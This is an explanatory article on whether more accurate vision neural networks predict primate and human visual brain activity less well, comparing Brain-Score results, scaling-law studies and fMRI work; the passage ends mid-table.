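# Do more accurate vision models become less humanlike?

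## What would it mean for a vision model to become less humanlike?

A vision model is a computer program that takes an image and returns a judgement about its contents, usually the name of the object in it. Nearly all current vision models are deep neural networks. Engineers want them for sorting photographs, reading medical scans and guiding vehicles, while neuroscientists and psychologists want them as working theories of how people and other primates see. For some years, networks that named more objects correctly also matched primate vision more closely, so the same progress served both groups. Since about 2022, several research groups have reported that the match stops improving or gets worse among the most accurate networks. Whether they are right depends a good deal on how one defines "accurate" and "match".

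### Networks, layers and representations

A deep neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. The network receives an image as a grid of pixel values. Each unit computes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer below, applies a simple operation, such as setting negative results to zero, and passes the result to the layer above. During training, an algorithm sets the weights by comparing the network's outputs for a large collection of example images with the desired outputs and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error.

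A layer's representation of an image is the pattern of activity that the image produces there. In a layer of 1,000 units, a photograph of a dog becomes a list of 1,000 numbers, and two photographs that produce similar lists count as similar for that layer. Brain areas also have representations. If a researcher shows a monkey the photograph and records from 168 neurons in one area, the 168 firing rates are a sample of that area's representation. The ventral stream, the pathway in the primate brain that supports object recognition, works in stages, as a network does. It starts in area V1, where neurons respond to edges, runs through V4, and ends in inferotemporal (IT) cortex, where activity distinguishes objects despite changes in their position, size and pose. The order of these areas roughly matches the order of a network's layers. According to the literature review in *STSBench*, a dataset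 of recordings from a different part of monkey visual cortex, early layers predict activity in V1 and later layers predict activity in V4 and IT.

ImageNet is a collection of photographs that researchers have long used to train and test vision models. A model's ImageNet accuracy is the share of ImageNet photographs held out from training that it assigns to the correct one of 1,000 classes. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.1%.

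Four kinds of model recur in this debate. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position in the image, so early layers detect local patterns and later layers combine them over larger areas. Vision transformers divide the image into patches and mix information between all the patches at every layer. Self-supervised models learn from images without labels, for example by learning to produce similar representations for two different crops of the same photograph. Image-text models learn to match images from the internet with their captions. The first two terms describe a network's structure and the last two describe its training, so a single model can be both a vision transformer and an image-text model.

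### Four ways to compare a model with people

In this literature, human alignment means measured agreement between a model and human or monkey vision. Much of the brain evidence comes from macaque monkeys, because researchers can implant electrodes in them but rarely in people.

A network's brain predictivity measures how well its units predict the responses of neurons in the brain, such as those in a monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Researchers record a neuron's responses to a few thousand images and feed the same images to the network. They use some of the images to fit a weighted sum of the network's unit activities to the neuron's responses, then use the same weights to predict its responses to the other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, typically the median over many neurons.

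Researchers can also compare which parts of an image matter to people and to a network for recognising it. People might mark a cat's ears and muzzle as the parts that identify it. For a network, researchers can calculate how strongly each pixel affects the output, and may find that the sofa under the cat matters as much as the cat. Both methods produce a feature importance map, and researchers can then correlate the two maps.

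Similarity judgements can be used to compare a network with people without brain recordings or correct answers. For example, people might be shown a strawberry, a banana and a fire engine and asked which is least like the others. Those who group by category will pick the fire engine. If the network's representations of the strawberry and the fire engine are the closest pair, perhaps because both are red, its odd one out is the banana, which differs from those people's choice. Odd-one-out accuracy is how often the network's choice matches the human one, and chance gives one in three.

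We can also compare which images people and models get wrong. Suppose a person and a network each name 80 out of 100 images correctly. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on about 64 images and both wrong on about 4, so they would agree on about 68. If they failed on exactly the same 20 images, they would agree on all 100. Error consistency measures how far their agreement exceeds the 68 expected from their accuracies alone.

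A network that does well on one of these comparisons may not do well on another. *Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) introduced a benchmark that averages three scores: how well a network predicts the responses of V4 neurons, how well it predicts those of IT neurons, and how closely its pattern of successes and failures in naming objects matches that of humans. Across the networks tested, the behavioural score correlated at 0.86 with the IT score and at 0.66 with the V4 score. These correlations suggest a common factor, but they are loose enough that the choice of measure can change which network ranks as most humanlike.

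### Noise ceilings and Pareto fronts

No model can predict a neuron's responses perfectly, because the neuron's firing rate varies even when a monkey sees the same picture repeatedly. Researchers estimate this variability by splitting the repeated showings into halves and correlating the average responses in the two halves. The result sets the noise ceiling, the highest score that the reliability of the data allows. For the IT recordings in Brain-Score, the ceiling was 0.817 and the best network scored 0.604, about three quarters of the ceiling. If the ceiling were 0.62, the same network would have almost no room to improve, and a small difference between two networks near that level could easily be luck.

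The halves in that calculation come from the same neuron in the same animal, but a ceiling can also be based on the similarity between different animals' brains. Schrimpf and colleagues point out that it may be unreasonable to ask one model to match every individual monkey. According to *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025), the similarity between two brains is typically lower than the ceiling from repeated data within one participant. So a model might fall well short of the usual ceiling and still resemble a monkey's brain as closely as another monkey's brain does. Schrimpf and colleagues could not estimate this lower ceiling directly because they had recordings from only two monkeys, the standard number in such experiments.

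A Pareto front is useful when two goals may compete, here accuracy and human alignment. It is the set of models that no other model beats on both. Four of the networks that Schrimpf and colleagues tested make a small example:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Brain-Score |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 57.7% | 0.488 |
| DenseNet-169 | 75.9% | 0.549 |
| Inception-v4 | 80.2% | 0.524 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 0.528 |

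DenseNet-169 beats AlexNet on both Brain-Score and accuracy, and PNASNet beats Inception-v4 on both. The Pareto front therefore consists of DenseNet-169, which has the higher Brain-Score, and PNASNet, which has the higher accuracy.

Such a front always slopes downwards, because it excludes any network that another network beats on both accuracy and alignment. The slope alone is therefore not evidence that higher accuracy reduces alignment. Stronger evidence would be that newer networks keep gaining accuracy without pushing the front outwards, or that alignment falls as accuracy rises in typical networks, not only the best ones.

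### The early history: better recognition, better brain models

The optimistic expectation dates from the first half of the 2010s. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded from 168 sites in the IT cortex of macaques while the monkeys viewed 5,760 images of animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables, pasted onto unrelated backgrounds at varying positions, sizes and angles. The team then generated thousands of small convolutional networks and measured how well each one sorted the objects into the eight categories and how well it predicted the IT recordings.

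Networks that categorised better also tended to predict IT responses better. The correlation was 0.55 among about 2,000 networks with randomly drawn settings, and 0.78 among another 2,000 or so that a search procedure had optimised for categorisation without using brain data. The best categorisers predicted IT as well as networks that the team had selected for predicting IT. Yamins and colleagues concluded that the next step was to "drive models further to the right along the x axis", towards human-level recognition, and see whether brain predictivity rose too. Their larger, four-layer network matched human performance on these tasks and predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT responses, nearly double the figure for the best earlier models.

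In the same paper, Yamins and colleagues also tested an imaginary observer with perfect access to every category label. It predicted the IT neurons better than chance but clearly worse than their network did, so perfect categorisation alone was not enough to make a model resemble IT as closely as the network did. The network's architecture also mattered, and the correlation held within the class of networks the team had chosen to search.

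In 2018, Schrimpf and colleagues compared dozens of networks using a composite measure called Brain-Score. Among networks below 70% ImageNet accuracy, accuracy correlated with Brain-Score at 0.92. Above 70% they found no significant correlation, and PNASNet, the most accurate network in the set, ranked 13th. A footnote in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) gives 0.92 as the correlation for IT prediction, but in the 2018 preprint that figure is for the composite score and only the less accurate networks. For IT alone, Schrimpf and colleagues give 0.80 in their text and 0.72 in the accompanying plot.

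Even the IT figure probably depends heavily on very weak networks. AlexNet, from 2012, scored 0.589 on IT, and PNASNet, which was 25 points more accurate on ImageNet, scored 0.590. The team's lightweight baseline network scored 0.592 with an ImageNet accuracy under 48%. Behavioural scores tracked accuracy more closely, with an overall correlation of 0.93, but the most accurate networks still scored lower than somewhat older ones. The results by 2018 thus showed scores rising strongly with accuracy among poor and middling networks, but no clear trend among good ones.

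### Plateau, decline and divergence

"Models are becoming less humanlike" can describe at least three different findings, and the evidence needed for each is different.

In a plateau, alignment stops rising as accuracy goes up, as in the 2018 result for networks above 70% accuracy. The networks may really have stopped becoming more brainlike, or the recordings may be too few or too noisy to show further gains. Schrimpf and colleagues said they could not yet tell which.

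A decline means that alignment falls, as Linsley and colleagues reported in 2023 for the prediction of IT neurons. A noise ceiling can hide an improvement but cannot by itself lower scores, so a decline needs another explanation. Sometimes the explanation is simple. Brain-Score's behavioural test, for example, compares networks with the human pattern of hits and misses, so a network that never erred could not get a perfect score. PNASNet clearly outperformed people on 214 of 5,520 test cases (about 4%), and each of these counted against it. People clearly outperformed PNASNet on about 35% of cases, so accuracy and agreement still had plenty of room to rise together. That room shrinks as a network approaches perfect accuracy.

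A vision model diverges from people when it reaches its answers by a different strategy, which can happen even when its accuracy is high. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) showed this with images of line segments, some of which contained a closed outline and some only open ones. People told the two apart 88% of the time, and ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, learned to do so 99.95% of the time. The network still coped with curved outlines and extra edges, but its performance dropped to near chance when the lines had a different width or colour, which should hardly affect people. The cue it had learned was apparently tied to the look of the training images.

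This experiment shows that one network differs from people, but showing that models are *becoming* less humanlike requires comparing a series of models. A network's strategy can become less humanlike without lowering its brain-prediction score, because the fitted weights draw on whichever of its units are useful. The score can also fall with no change of strategy if the fitting procedure suits some networks better than others.

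Authors often make the three claims together. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in the abstract of *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, write that alignment is "plateauing—and in some cases worsening" and that the adoption of different visual strategies may be the reason. The first part is about scores, and the second is a hypothesis about their cause.

### Accuracy, scale and capability

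The question also depends on which measure of accuracy rises as alignment falls. Most of this literature uses ImageNet accuracy, although Yamins and colleagues used accuracy on their own eight-category task. Brain-Score lists ImageNet accuracy as an engineering benchmark but, according to *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024), leaves it out of the final score, so the score can be plotted against ImageNet accuracy.

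Scale, as distinct from accuracy, is the number of parameters (the adjustable weights), the amount of training data, or the amount of computation used to train a model. Larger models tend to be more accurate, but a better training recipe can also raise accuracy at the same size. The distinction matters because accuracy and scale can relate to humanlikeness in opposite ways. Linsley and colleagues argue that more accurate networks predict IT worse, but they acknowledge other studies in which scaling models up made their behaviour in perceptual experiments more like that of people.

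General capability, meaning how well a system does across many different tasks, is broader still and has no agreed measure. ImageNet accuracy was a fair stand-in while networks were weak, but it is a poor one for the most accurate networks. Some ImageNet photographs contain several objects but carry a label for only one, so a model can be marked wrong for naming something that is really there. On a corrected version that accepts several labels, Linsley, Feng and Serre counted 111 networks (30% of those they tested) within the range of human accuracy, and four above it. Two networks in that group may have nearly the same ImageNet score but differ greatly in what else they can do. A finding that alignment falls as ImageNet accuracy rises is therefore only indirect evidence about more capable systems in general.

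Those systems might instead become more humanlike as they improve. Under the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, improving models converge on one shared statistical model of reality, and human vision may approximate that same reality.

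## Do more accurate models predict the visual brain less well?

In 2023 Linsley and colleagues reported that networks became worse at predicting IT cortex as their ImageNet accuracy rose. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks themselves and found that the networks' ability to predict brain responses stops improving but does not decline. Both groups used the Brain-Score procedure, and for part of their work they used the same recordings from 168 sites in IT. Most of the disagreement must therefore come from which networks each group chose and how it summarised the scores.

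### How Brain-Score grades a network

The standard V4 and IT scores come from an experiment in which two macaques saw 2,560 greyscale images, each with one object pasted onto a natural background. Each image appeared about 50 times, in random order, for 100 milliseconds at a time with a 100-millisecond gap afterwards. For each image and recording site, Schrimpf and colleagues averaged the firing rate between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared, when IT carries most of its information about object category. For IT, this gives a table with 2,560 rows (images) and 168 columns (sites).

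Next the researchers show the same images to the network and record its units' activity. They have to choose which layer to compare with IT, since a 150-layer network has no layer designated as the counterpart of a brain area. Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues (2019), in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*, describe the usual solution, which is to score many layers and report the most predictive one. This gives a deep network more chances than a shallow one to score well by luck. Since the most accurate networks tend to be deep, this bias should, if anything, hide a decline in how well more accurate networks predict IT.

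The third step is to fit a linear map from the layer to the neurons. A layer can have many thousands of units, far more than there are images, and a weighted sum with that many free weights could fit any set of responses, even if the units were unrelated to them. Schrimpf and colleagues therefore first reduce the layer to 1,000 numbers per image, keeping the combinations of units that vary most across a sample of ImageNet photographs. Partial least squares regression then extracts the 25 combinations of those numbers that best track the neurons' responses, and predicts each neuron's response as a weighted sum of those 25.

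They fit the weights on 90% of the images (2,304) and then predict the responses to the remaining 256. They do this ten times, so that each image is in the test set once. The network's raw IT score is the median correlation over the 168 sites, averaged over the ten rounds.

A layer can score highly on this measure if weighted sums of its units predict the neurons' responses well, even if no single unit behaves like any particular neuron. That makes the test lenient, and some researchers doubt that it is the right one.

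The last step is to divide by the noise ceiling. The standard pipeline, as *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2023) describes it, computes a separate ceiling for each neuron from the two halves of the repeated showings. Each half has only about 25 showings, which makes it noisier than the full set, so researchers usually correct the ceiling upward to what the full set would give.

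*Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) reports that this split-half reliability limits the share of variance a model could explain, though researchers often treat it as the highest correlation a model could reach. Variance explained is the square of a correlation, so the highest possible correlation is the square root of the reliability. For the IT recordings in Brain-Score, which have a reliability of 0.817, that is about 0.90. The best network of 2018 scored 0.604, which is 67% of the highest possible correlation, whereas dividing by 0.817 gives 74%. Using the square root makes the best models appear to have more room to improve, but it hardly affects comparisons between models on the same neurons, because it lowers every model's score in roughly the same proportion.

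### Linsley and colleagues' evidence for a decline

Brain-Score's developers had already seen its link with accuracy weaken among the more accurate networks. In response, Kubilius and colleagues built CORnet-S, a shallow network with four stages named after V1, V2, V4 and IT. The last three stages are recurrent, meaning that each takes its own output back as input. CORnet-S classified only 73.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly but had the highest Brain-Score at the time.

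Four years later Linsley and colleagues went further and argued that gains in accuracy had begun to make models worse at predicting the visual brain. They took scores for 104 networks from the Brain-Score website and plotted ImageNet accuracy against IT score on three sets of recordings. In all three, the most accurate networks were not the best predictors of IT, and the best attainable IT score fell as accuracy rose.

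More accurate models may have predicted the monkeys' brain activity less well only because the monkeys saw unusual pictures. These showed objects pasted onto unrelated backgrounds, which a network tuned to ordinary photographs might handle poorly. Linsley and colleagues tested how unusual these standard images were by training a simple classifier on a network's representations to tell them from ImageNet photographs. It succeeded 98.7% of the time. They then turned to another set of recordings, made with high-resolution colour photographs, which the classifier could tell from ImageNet photographs only 56.5% of the time, close to chance.

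In these recordings, two monkeys each saw a different set of 14 images. Each image appeared many times in slightly different positions while the monkey held its gaze on a fixed point, so a neuron that responds to only a small part of the visual field was exposed to one part of the image after another. This produced a map, for each neuron and image, of the parts of the image that excite the neuron. The data came from 95 neurons, 63 in two areas of IT in the first monkey and 32 in one area in the second. All were in face patches, regions that brain scans had shown to respond strongly to faces.

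Linsley and colleagues adapted the Brain-Score procedure to these maps. They cut each image into patches matching the positions at which the neurons' responses to it were recorded, 4,046 patches for the first monkey and 1,134 for the second. They then predicted the neurons' response to each patch of an image left out of the fitting. As in the standard procedure, each network's score came from its best layer.

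They scored 135 networks this way: 62 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet alone, 25 vision transformers, 23 networks trained on additional data, 10 self-supervised networks, and 15 trained to be robust to noise or to adversarial examples (images altered slightly to fool a network). The trade-off appeared again in both monkeys, and neither self-supervision nor robustness training removed it. The maps also gave a hint about why. The neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and things that go with faces, whereas the units that best fitted them in the very accurate ResNetv2-152x4 responded strongly to the background.

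However, the example Linsley and colleagues use to illustrate the decline is odd. They report that ConvNeXt-tiny, with an ImageNet accuracy of 74.3%, and ResNetv2-152x4, at 84.9%, predict the neurons equally well. That is disappointing for anyone who expected better recognition to yield better brain models, but it shows a plateau rather than a decline.

The stronger claim rests on the Pareto front, but every Pareto front slopes downward, so the slope cannot show that typical networks get worse at predicting IT as accuracy rises. The better evidence is that none of the most accurate networks predicted IT as well as the best predictors did, and this held in several independent sets of recordings.

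The recordings use only fourteen images per animal, and thousands of patches do not make up for this, since neighbouring patches share much of their content. Faces are also not an ImageNet category, which Linsley and colleagues concede could bias the result in ways that are hard to predict. They reply that many ImageNet photographs contain faces and that these neurons respond to other things too. Their best argument seems to be that the three Brain-Score datasets, which do not come from face patches, show the same trade-off.

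Their noise ceiling is also unusual. They could not use the usual split into halves because the monkeys did not see the same part of an image repeatedly at the same position. Instead, for each neuron and image, they took the highest correlation with any other recorded neuron. Two perfectly reliable neurons with different preferences would correlate weakly and give a ceiling that is too low, while two neighbours that share the same random fluctuations would give one that is too high. As with the square-root problem, this makes the absolute scores hard to interpret but should have little effect on the networks' ranking.

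A noise ceiling does not seem to be holding the accurate networks back, though. Linsley and colleagues trained six networks with the neural harmonizer, a method that pushes a network to rely on the same parts of an image as people do. These networks predicted the neurons significantly better than the best of the 135, so there was still room to improve on ordinary training.

### The 2025 update: a turning point near 70%

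In the later paper, Linsley, Feng and Serre returned to the Brain-Score website, which by then included newer networks. They found that IT scores rose until ImageNet accuracy reached about 70% and then fell, rather than following the single downward trend. At the peak, the best networks explained roughly half of the variance in the neurons' responses. The network at the turning point was VOneGRCNN-52e, a recurrent convolutional network.

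The trend lines follow what the paper calls the Pareto frontier of neural alignment, or the best-case predictions. A true Pareto front cannot have a rising section, so the lines must instead trace the best IT predictors at each level of accuracy. Such lines do not have to fall, so their fall is more informative than the slope in the 2023 plots.

Anyone can submit a network to Brain-Score under a pseudonym, so it is often unclear how a network there was trained. For a cleaner comparison, Linsley, Feng and Serre took several hundred networks from TIMM, a public library that implements a decade of computer vision models in one standard way. The last stage of training for every network was ImageNet classification. They measured accuracy on the corrected, multi-label version of ImageNet.

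The relation reversed again, this time at the accuracy of TResNet, a version of the standard ResNet tuned to run fast on graphics processors. More accurate classifiers predicted IT better up to that point and worse beyond it. Using the original ImageNet labels, or harder test sets, gave similar reversals.

EVA-02, released in 2023, is one of the few networks that beat people on the corrected ImageNet, yet its brain predictivity only equalled that of MobileNetV3, a compact network from 2019. This counts as a decline only if the networks in between, such as TResNet, predicted IT clearly better than MobileNetV3. The paper's trend lines imply that they did, though these again describe the best networks at each level of accuracy.

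The paper is not quite clear about which neurons this second analysis used. The main text cites the standard Brain-Score recordings, but the plot's caption cites the spatially mapped recordings from the 2023 study. Other wording in the paper, such as "image-mapped ITC responses", suggests the analysis used the spatially mapped recordings. If so, the TResNet reversal comes from a larger test on some or all of the same 95 or so neurons, and is not independent confirmation from new animals.

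Linsley, Feng and Serre also asked which features of a network's design are associated with better brain predictivity. They split the networks by accuracy into two groups, with TResNet as the dividing point, and used analysis of variance, which estimates how much of the spread in a score each factor accounts for. The factors included whether the network was a convolutional network or a transformer, its number of layers and parameters, its input image size, and whether it had trained on internet-scale collections of images or captioned images. In the less accurate group, higher ImageNet accuracy and more training data were both associated with better predictions of IT. In the more accurate group, no design choice explained the differences between networks.

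The paper concludes that the strategies behind superhuman accuracy are "uncorrelated with those that govern primate vision", which is a weaker claim than that they make models worse at predicting the brain. If bigger networks, more data or newer architectures lowered brain predictivity, at least one of these factors should have shown a harmful effect in the more accurate group. None did, as one would expect if typical networks had reached a plateau. The test could also have missed a real effect, since the factors tend to occur together (the largest networks usually have the most training data) and are therefore hard to separate even with a hundred or more networks.

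### Training 600 networks under controlled conditions

Networks from a public library differ in many ways at once. A network from 2023 may have more parameters than one from 2016, as well as a different architecture, longer training, more training images and larger inputs. If it predicts IT worse, no one can tell which difference is responsible. Gokce and Schrimpf trained their networks from scratch so that they could vary one thing at a time.

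They used standard architectures: AlexNet, five sizes of ResNet, three of EfficientNet, four each of the vision transformer and ConvNeXt, and CORnet-S. They also built 33 variants of the smallest ResNet by making it wider, narrower, deeper or shallower, and four variants of ConvNeXt and the transformer. The training images came from ImageNet or from EcoSet, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. They trained on the full sets and on subsets with 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 or 300 images per category, and repeated many of the smallest runs with three random seeds.

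The authors then scored each network on five Brain-Score tests. Four measured brain predictivity in V1, V2, V4 and IT, using 102, 103, 88 and 168 neurons or recording sites respectively. The V1 and V2 tests used 315 images of textures, and the V4 and IT tests used the 2,560 images described above. The fifth, a behavioural test, compared each network's pattern of confusions on 240 images with people's. The authors chose the layer for each brain area using the version of the network trained on the full dataset, and used the same layer for the versions trained on less data. Because they had selected layers and scored networks on the same data, they checked their scores by submitting a diverse set of networks to a private part of Brain-Score. The two sets of scores agreed almost perfectly.

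More computation improved scores on all five tests, with the largest gain in the behavioural score, followed by IT, V4, V2 and V1. Training on more images helped more than adding parameters. Gokce and Schrimpf estimated that extra computation improves alignment most when the data increase in proportion to computation to the power 0.7 and the parameters in proportion to computation to the power 0.3. With ten times the computation, one would use about five times the data and twice the parameters.

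Brain predictivity levelled off as either the networks or the training sets grew. It approached a ceiling of 0.44 when larger networks were trained on the full data, and 0.46 for ImageNet and 0.48 for EcoSet when the training set was enlarged. Architecture mattered mostly with little or no training data. Convolutional networks had noticeable brain predictivity even before training, and recurrence gave CORnet-S a lead when data were scarce, but with enough images the architectures converged on similar scores. The recurrence that had put CORnet-S at the top in 2019 thus seems to reduce the data a network needs without raising its final score.

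Two variations on the training method did not remove the plateau in brain predictivity. In self-supervised ResNets, too, behavioural alignment rose while brain predictivity flattened. Fine-tuning networks on adversarial examples improved their scores, but the improved networks lay along the curve already fitted to ordinary networks.

### The fitted curves, worked through

Gokce and Schrimpf summarised these trends with a power law, the kind of formula that researchers use to describe how language models improve with size. They define misalignment L as one minus the alignment score S, and fit

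L = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is the computation spent on training. E is the misalignment that would remain with unlimited computation, A sets how much misalignment there is to remove, and α sets how fast it disappears. C counts arithmetic operations in units of 10^13, so C = 1 stands for ten trillion additions and multiplications. The two fitted curves, rewritten in terms of S, are:

Brain predictivity: S = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

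Behavioural alignment: S = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

Take a training run of 10^19 operations. In the authors' units, C is 10^6. For brain predictivity, C^(−0.16) is 10^(−0.96), or about 0.11. Multiplying by 0.55 gives 0.06, and subtracting from 0.48 leaves 0.42. For behaviour, C^(−0.06) is 10^(−0.36), or about 0.44, which gives 1 − 0.61 = 0.39. The same arithmetic for smaller and larger runs gives the following:

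| Operations in training | Brain predictivity | Behavioural alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 10^19 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10^22 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| 10^25 | 0.47 | 0.73 |

A thousandfold increase in computation, from 10^19 to 10^22 operations, adds 0.04 to brain predictivity and 0.21 to behavioural alignment. The next thousandfold increase adds only 0.01 to brain predictivity, because the score is already close to its limit of 0.48. According to the curve, no amount of computation would take such networks past this limit, which is about half the score that the recordings allow.

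The behavioural curve has no such limit, but it climbs slowly. To reach an alignment of 0.9, the term 1.4 × C^(−0.06) has to shrink to 0.1, so C^0.06 must equal 14. That makes C about 10^19 units, or 10^32 operations, vastly more than anyone has used to train a model. This estimate is very sensitive to rounding, because the published exponent of 0.06 could stand for anything from 0.055 to 0.065, which gives a range from about 10^34 down to 10^31 operations.

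Gokce and Schrimpf warn that their functions may not hold beyond the sizes they tested. The function for behaviour is especially doubtful because it approaches a perfect score of 1, which a network that made no errors could not get on this test. The curve should bend somewhere above human accuracy, but a formula fitted mostly to weaker networks cannot show where.

In these experiments, behavioural alignment closely tracked classification accuracy, but brain predictivity did so only up to a point. A network can therefore become more humanlike in how it names and confuses objects without its internal activity becoming any better at predicting the responses of neurons in the monkey visual system.

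### Why one group finds a decline and the other a plateau

Using ready-made networks, as Linsley and colleagues did, does not by itself produce a decline in brain predictivity. The most accurate networks in such a collection may share some feature of their training that hurts brain predictivity, such as very large input images or a long final round of tuning on ImageNet, and networks trained under controlled conditions would not show that effect. But Gokce and Schrimpf also tested 94 ready-made networks, including versions of CLIP, an image-text model, and DINOv2, a self-supervised one, both trained on far larger collections than ImageNet. These had better behavioural alignment, and their brain predictivity levelled off just as it did in the controlled networks.

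The horizontal axis differs too. Linsley and colleagues plot scores against ImageNet accuracy, and Gokce and Schrimpf mainly against computation or the number of parameters. A better training recipe can add several points of accuracy without adding parameters. If the methods that add the last few points also make models predict the brain less well, the effect could be visible in a plot against accuracy but blurred in one against computation or parameters. However, Gokce and Schrimpf also plotted their controlled networks against accuracy, and brain predictivity flattened there as well.

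How the points are summarised probably matters more. Linsley, Feng and Serre drew their lines through the best predictors at each level of accuracy, whereas Gokce and Schrimpf fitted curves to all the networks in an analysis. The best of a large group tends to beat the best of a small group even if the groups are equally good on average. If IT scores followed the same bell curve at every level of accuracy, the best of 40 networks would typically lie about 2.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of four only about 1. A line through the best networks would then fall steeply towards the highest accuracies, where there are few networks, even though accuracy made no difference. Only four networks in the 2025 comparison exceeded human accuracy, so this is a serious worry for the far end of the line, but less so for the 111 networks within the human range.

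Gokce and Schrimpf's method, by contrast, is biased against finding a decline, because the kind of power law they fitted can rise and level off but cannot rise and then fall. If brain predictivity dropped slightly among the strongest networks, the fitted curve would pass through the middle of those points and still look like a plateau. Their formula measures where the plateau lies but doesn't test whether predictivity declines after it.

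The two groups also studied different ranges of accuracy. Most of the networks that Gokce and Schrimpf trained saw at most 1.5 million images, and many saw only a few thousand, so their data are densest among weak and middling networks. The decline that Linsley, Feng and Serre describe runs from the accuracy of a good ImageNet network up to that of EVA-02. The 94 ready-made networks partly fill this gap, but Gokce and Schrimpf plotted them against the number of parameters, where a modest decline among only the most accurate few would be easy to miss.

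Finally, the two studies scored different sets of brain areas. Linsley and colleagues predicted only IT, and in the spatially mapped recordings only face patches within IT. Gokce and Schrimpf's neural curve averages all four areas, including V1 and V2, where extra computation brought the smallest gains. Averaging would dilute a decline that occurred only in IT, but their results by area show no sign of one. IT gained more from computation than any other brain area they tested.

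The evidence for a plateau is much stronger than the evidence for a fall. Both groups find that, across hundreds of networks and several sets of recordings, better recognition eventually stops producing better predictions of neurons. Linsley, Feng and Serre place the turning point near an ImageNet accuracy of 70%, while Gokce and Schrimpf give no threshold. The case for a fall depends on the best networks at each level of accuracy, and much of it on a small number of neurons in two monkeys. A more decisive comparison would fit a trend to all of the several hundred TIMM networks above TResNet's accuracy, as well as to the best of them, and repeat the analysis on recordings from other animals.

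## Does the answer depend on the brain data and the scoring method?

The evidence for a decline in brain predictivity comes mostly from a few macaques and one scoring method, which fits a weighted sum of a network's units to each neuron. Human brain data might show a different trend, and so might other ways of scoring the macaque data.

### Human brain scans

Most human data come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). fMRI tracks changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels, each containing a very large number of neurons. The signal is slow and coarse, but one scan covers the whole brain.

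Early work with human data suggested that quite different networks can predict the brain about equally well. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues measured how closely nine architectures reproduced the similarities among 62 object images in human IT cortex (*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*). All nine did well after they were trained on a task and fitted to the brain data.

In October 2024, Conwell and colleagues published a larger comparison of models and brains in *Nature Communications*. According to the summary in *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026), vastly different architectures could match the brain to a similar degree, and the factor that most consistently affected the match was the variety of images a model had trained on, its "visual diet". Neither finding is about accuracy itself, but if both are right, moving from convolutional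 networks to transformers should neither help nor hurt brain predictivity. The most accurate networks should gain a little, if anything, because they often train on larger and more varied image collections.

Some of Höfling and colleagues' own data fit this account. Of the 47 models they tested, 26 shared the same architecture and the same 4 million indoor scenes, and differed only in the task they had learned. All 26 matched human visual cortex worse than the other models did, although the tasks may be part of the reason.

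Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained eight versions of DINOv3, a self-supervised vision transformer from Meta, to test the effects of size, training length and image type separately. They compared the models with fMRI scans of eight people, who had each viewed 10,000 photographs of natural scenes, and with recordings of four people made by magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the brain's magnetic fields and shows the timing of responses more precisely than fMRI. Their main measure, the encoding score, is brain predictivity computed for voxels instead of neurons.

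Training length mattered most. The largest model (7 billion parameters) had an average encoding score across voxels of 0.03 before training and 0.09 after, when its best voxel reached 0.45. The model reached half of its final score after about 2% of the training. Areas close to V1 reached half of their final scores earlier than areas in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The correlation between an area's distance from V1 and when it reached half of its final score was 0.91.

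Larger models also scored higher. The four versions in the size comparison had 21 million, 86 million, 300 million and 1.1 billion parameters and scored 0.096, 0.101, 0.105 and 0.107, respectively. A 52-fold increase in parameters raised the score by only 0.011. Most of this gain came in higher-level areas, such as two regions of the prefrontal cortex, and the least came in V1 and V2.

To test the effect of image type, Raugel and colleagues trained the 300-million-parameter version separately on 10 million photographs taken by people (including Instagram posts and street views), 10 million satellite images, and 10 million microscope images of cells. Training improved the match with the brain in every case, but the model trained on the photographs matched it best, in both V1 and the prefrontal cortex. Satellite and cell images share some low-level statistics with everyday scenes, which may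 be why they helped.

These results contradict the idea that models generally become less brainlike as they grow and train for longer, but they don't rule out a decline among the most accurate ImageNet classifiers. Raugel and colleagues varied size and training, and did not compare models by ImageNet accuracy. They also studied one family of models that learns without labels, whereas the pretrained networks that Linsley, Feng and Serre took from the TIMM library had all finished their training on ImageNet classification. Since size helped least in early visual areas and most in the prefrontal cortex, brain predictivity could also level off in the visual cortex while still rising elsewhere.

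The 7-billion-parameter model, which the comparison leaves out, does not fit the size trend. Its score of 0.09 is slightly below the smallest model's. The two scores may average over different voxels or stages of training, so the gap may mean nothing, but it is a reason not to assume that the trend continues past 1.1 billion parameters.

### Why very different models can get the same score

Raugel and colleagues' encoding score uses a fitted linear map, as Brain-Score does. Two very different models can get the same score with such a map. For example, suppose a neuron fires 4 spikes if an object is an animal and 2 more if the object is large. Model A has one unit for each property. Model B has two units that each respond to a mix of the two properties, and a third that responds to a brick wall in the background.

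| Image | Neuron | A1: animal | A2: large | B1: mixture | B2: mixture | B3: brick wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse in a field | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
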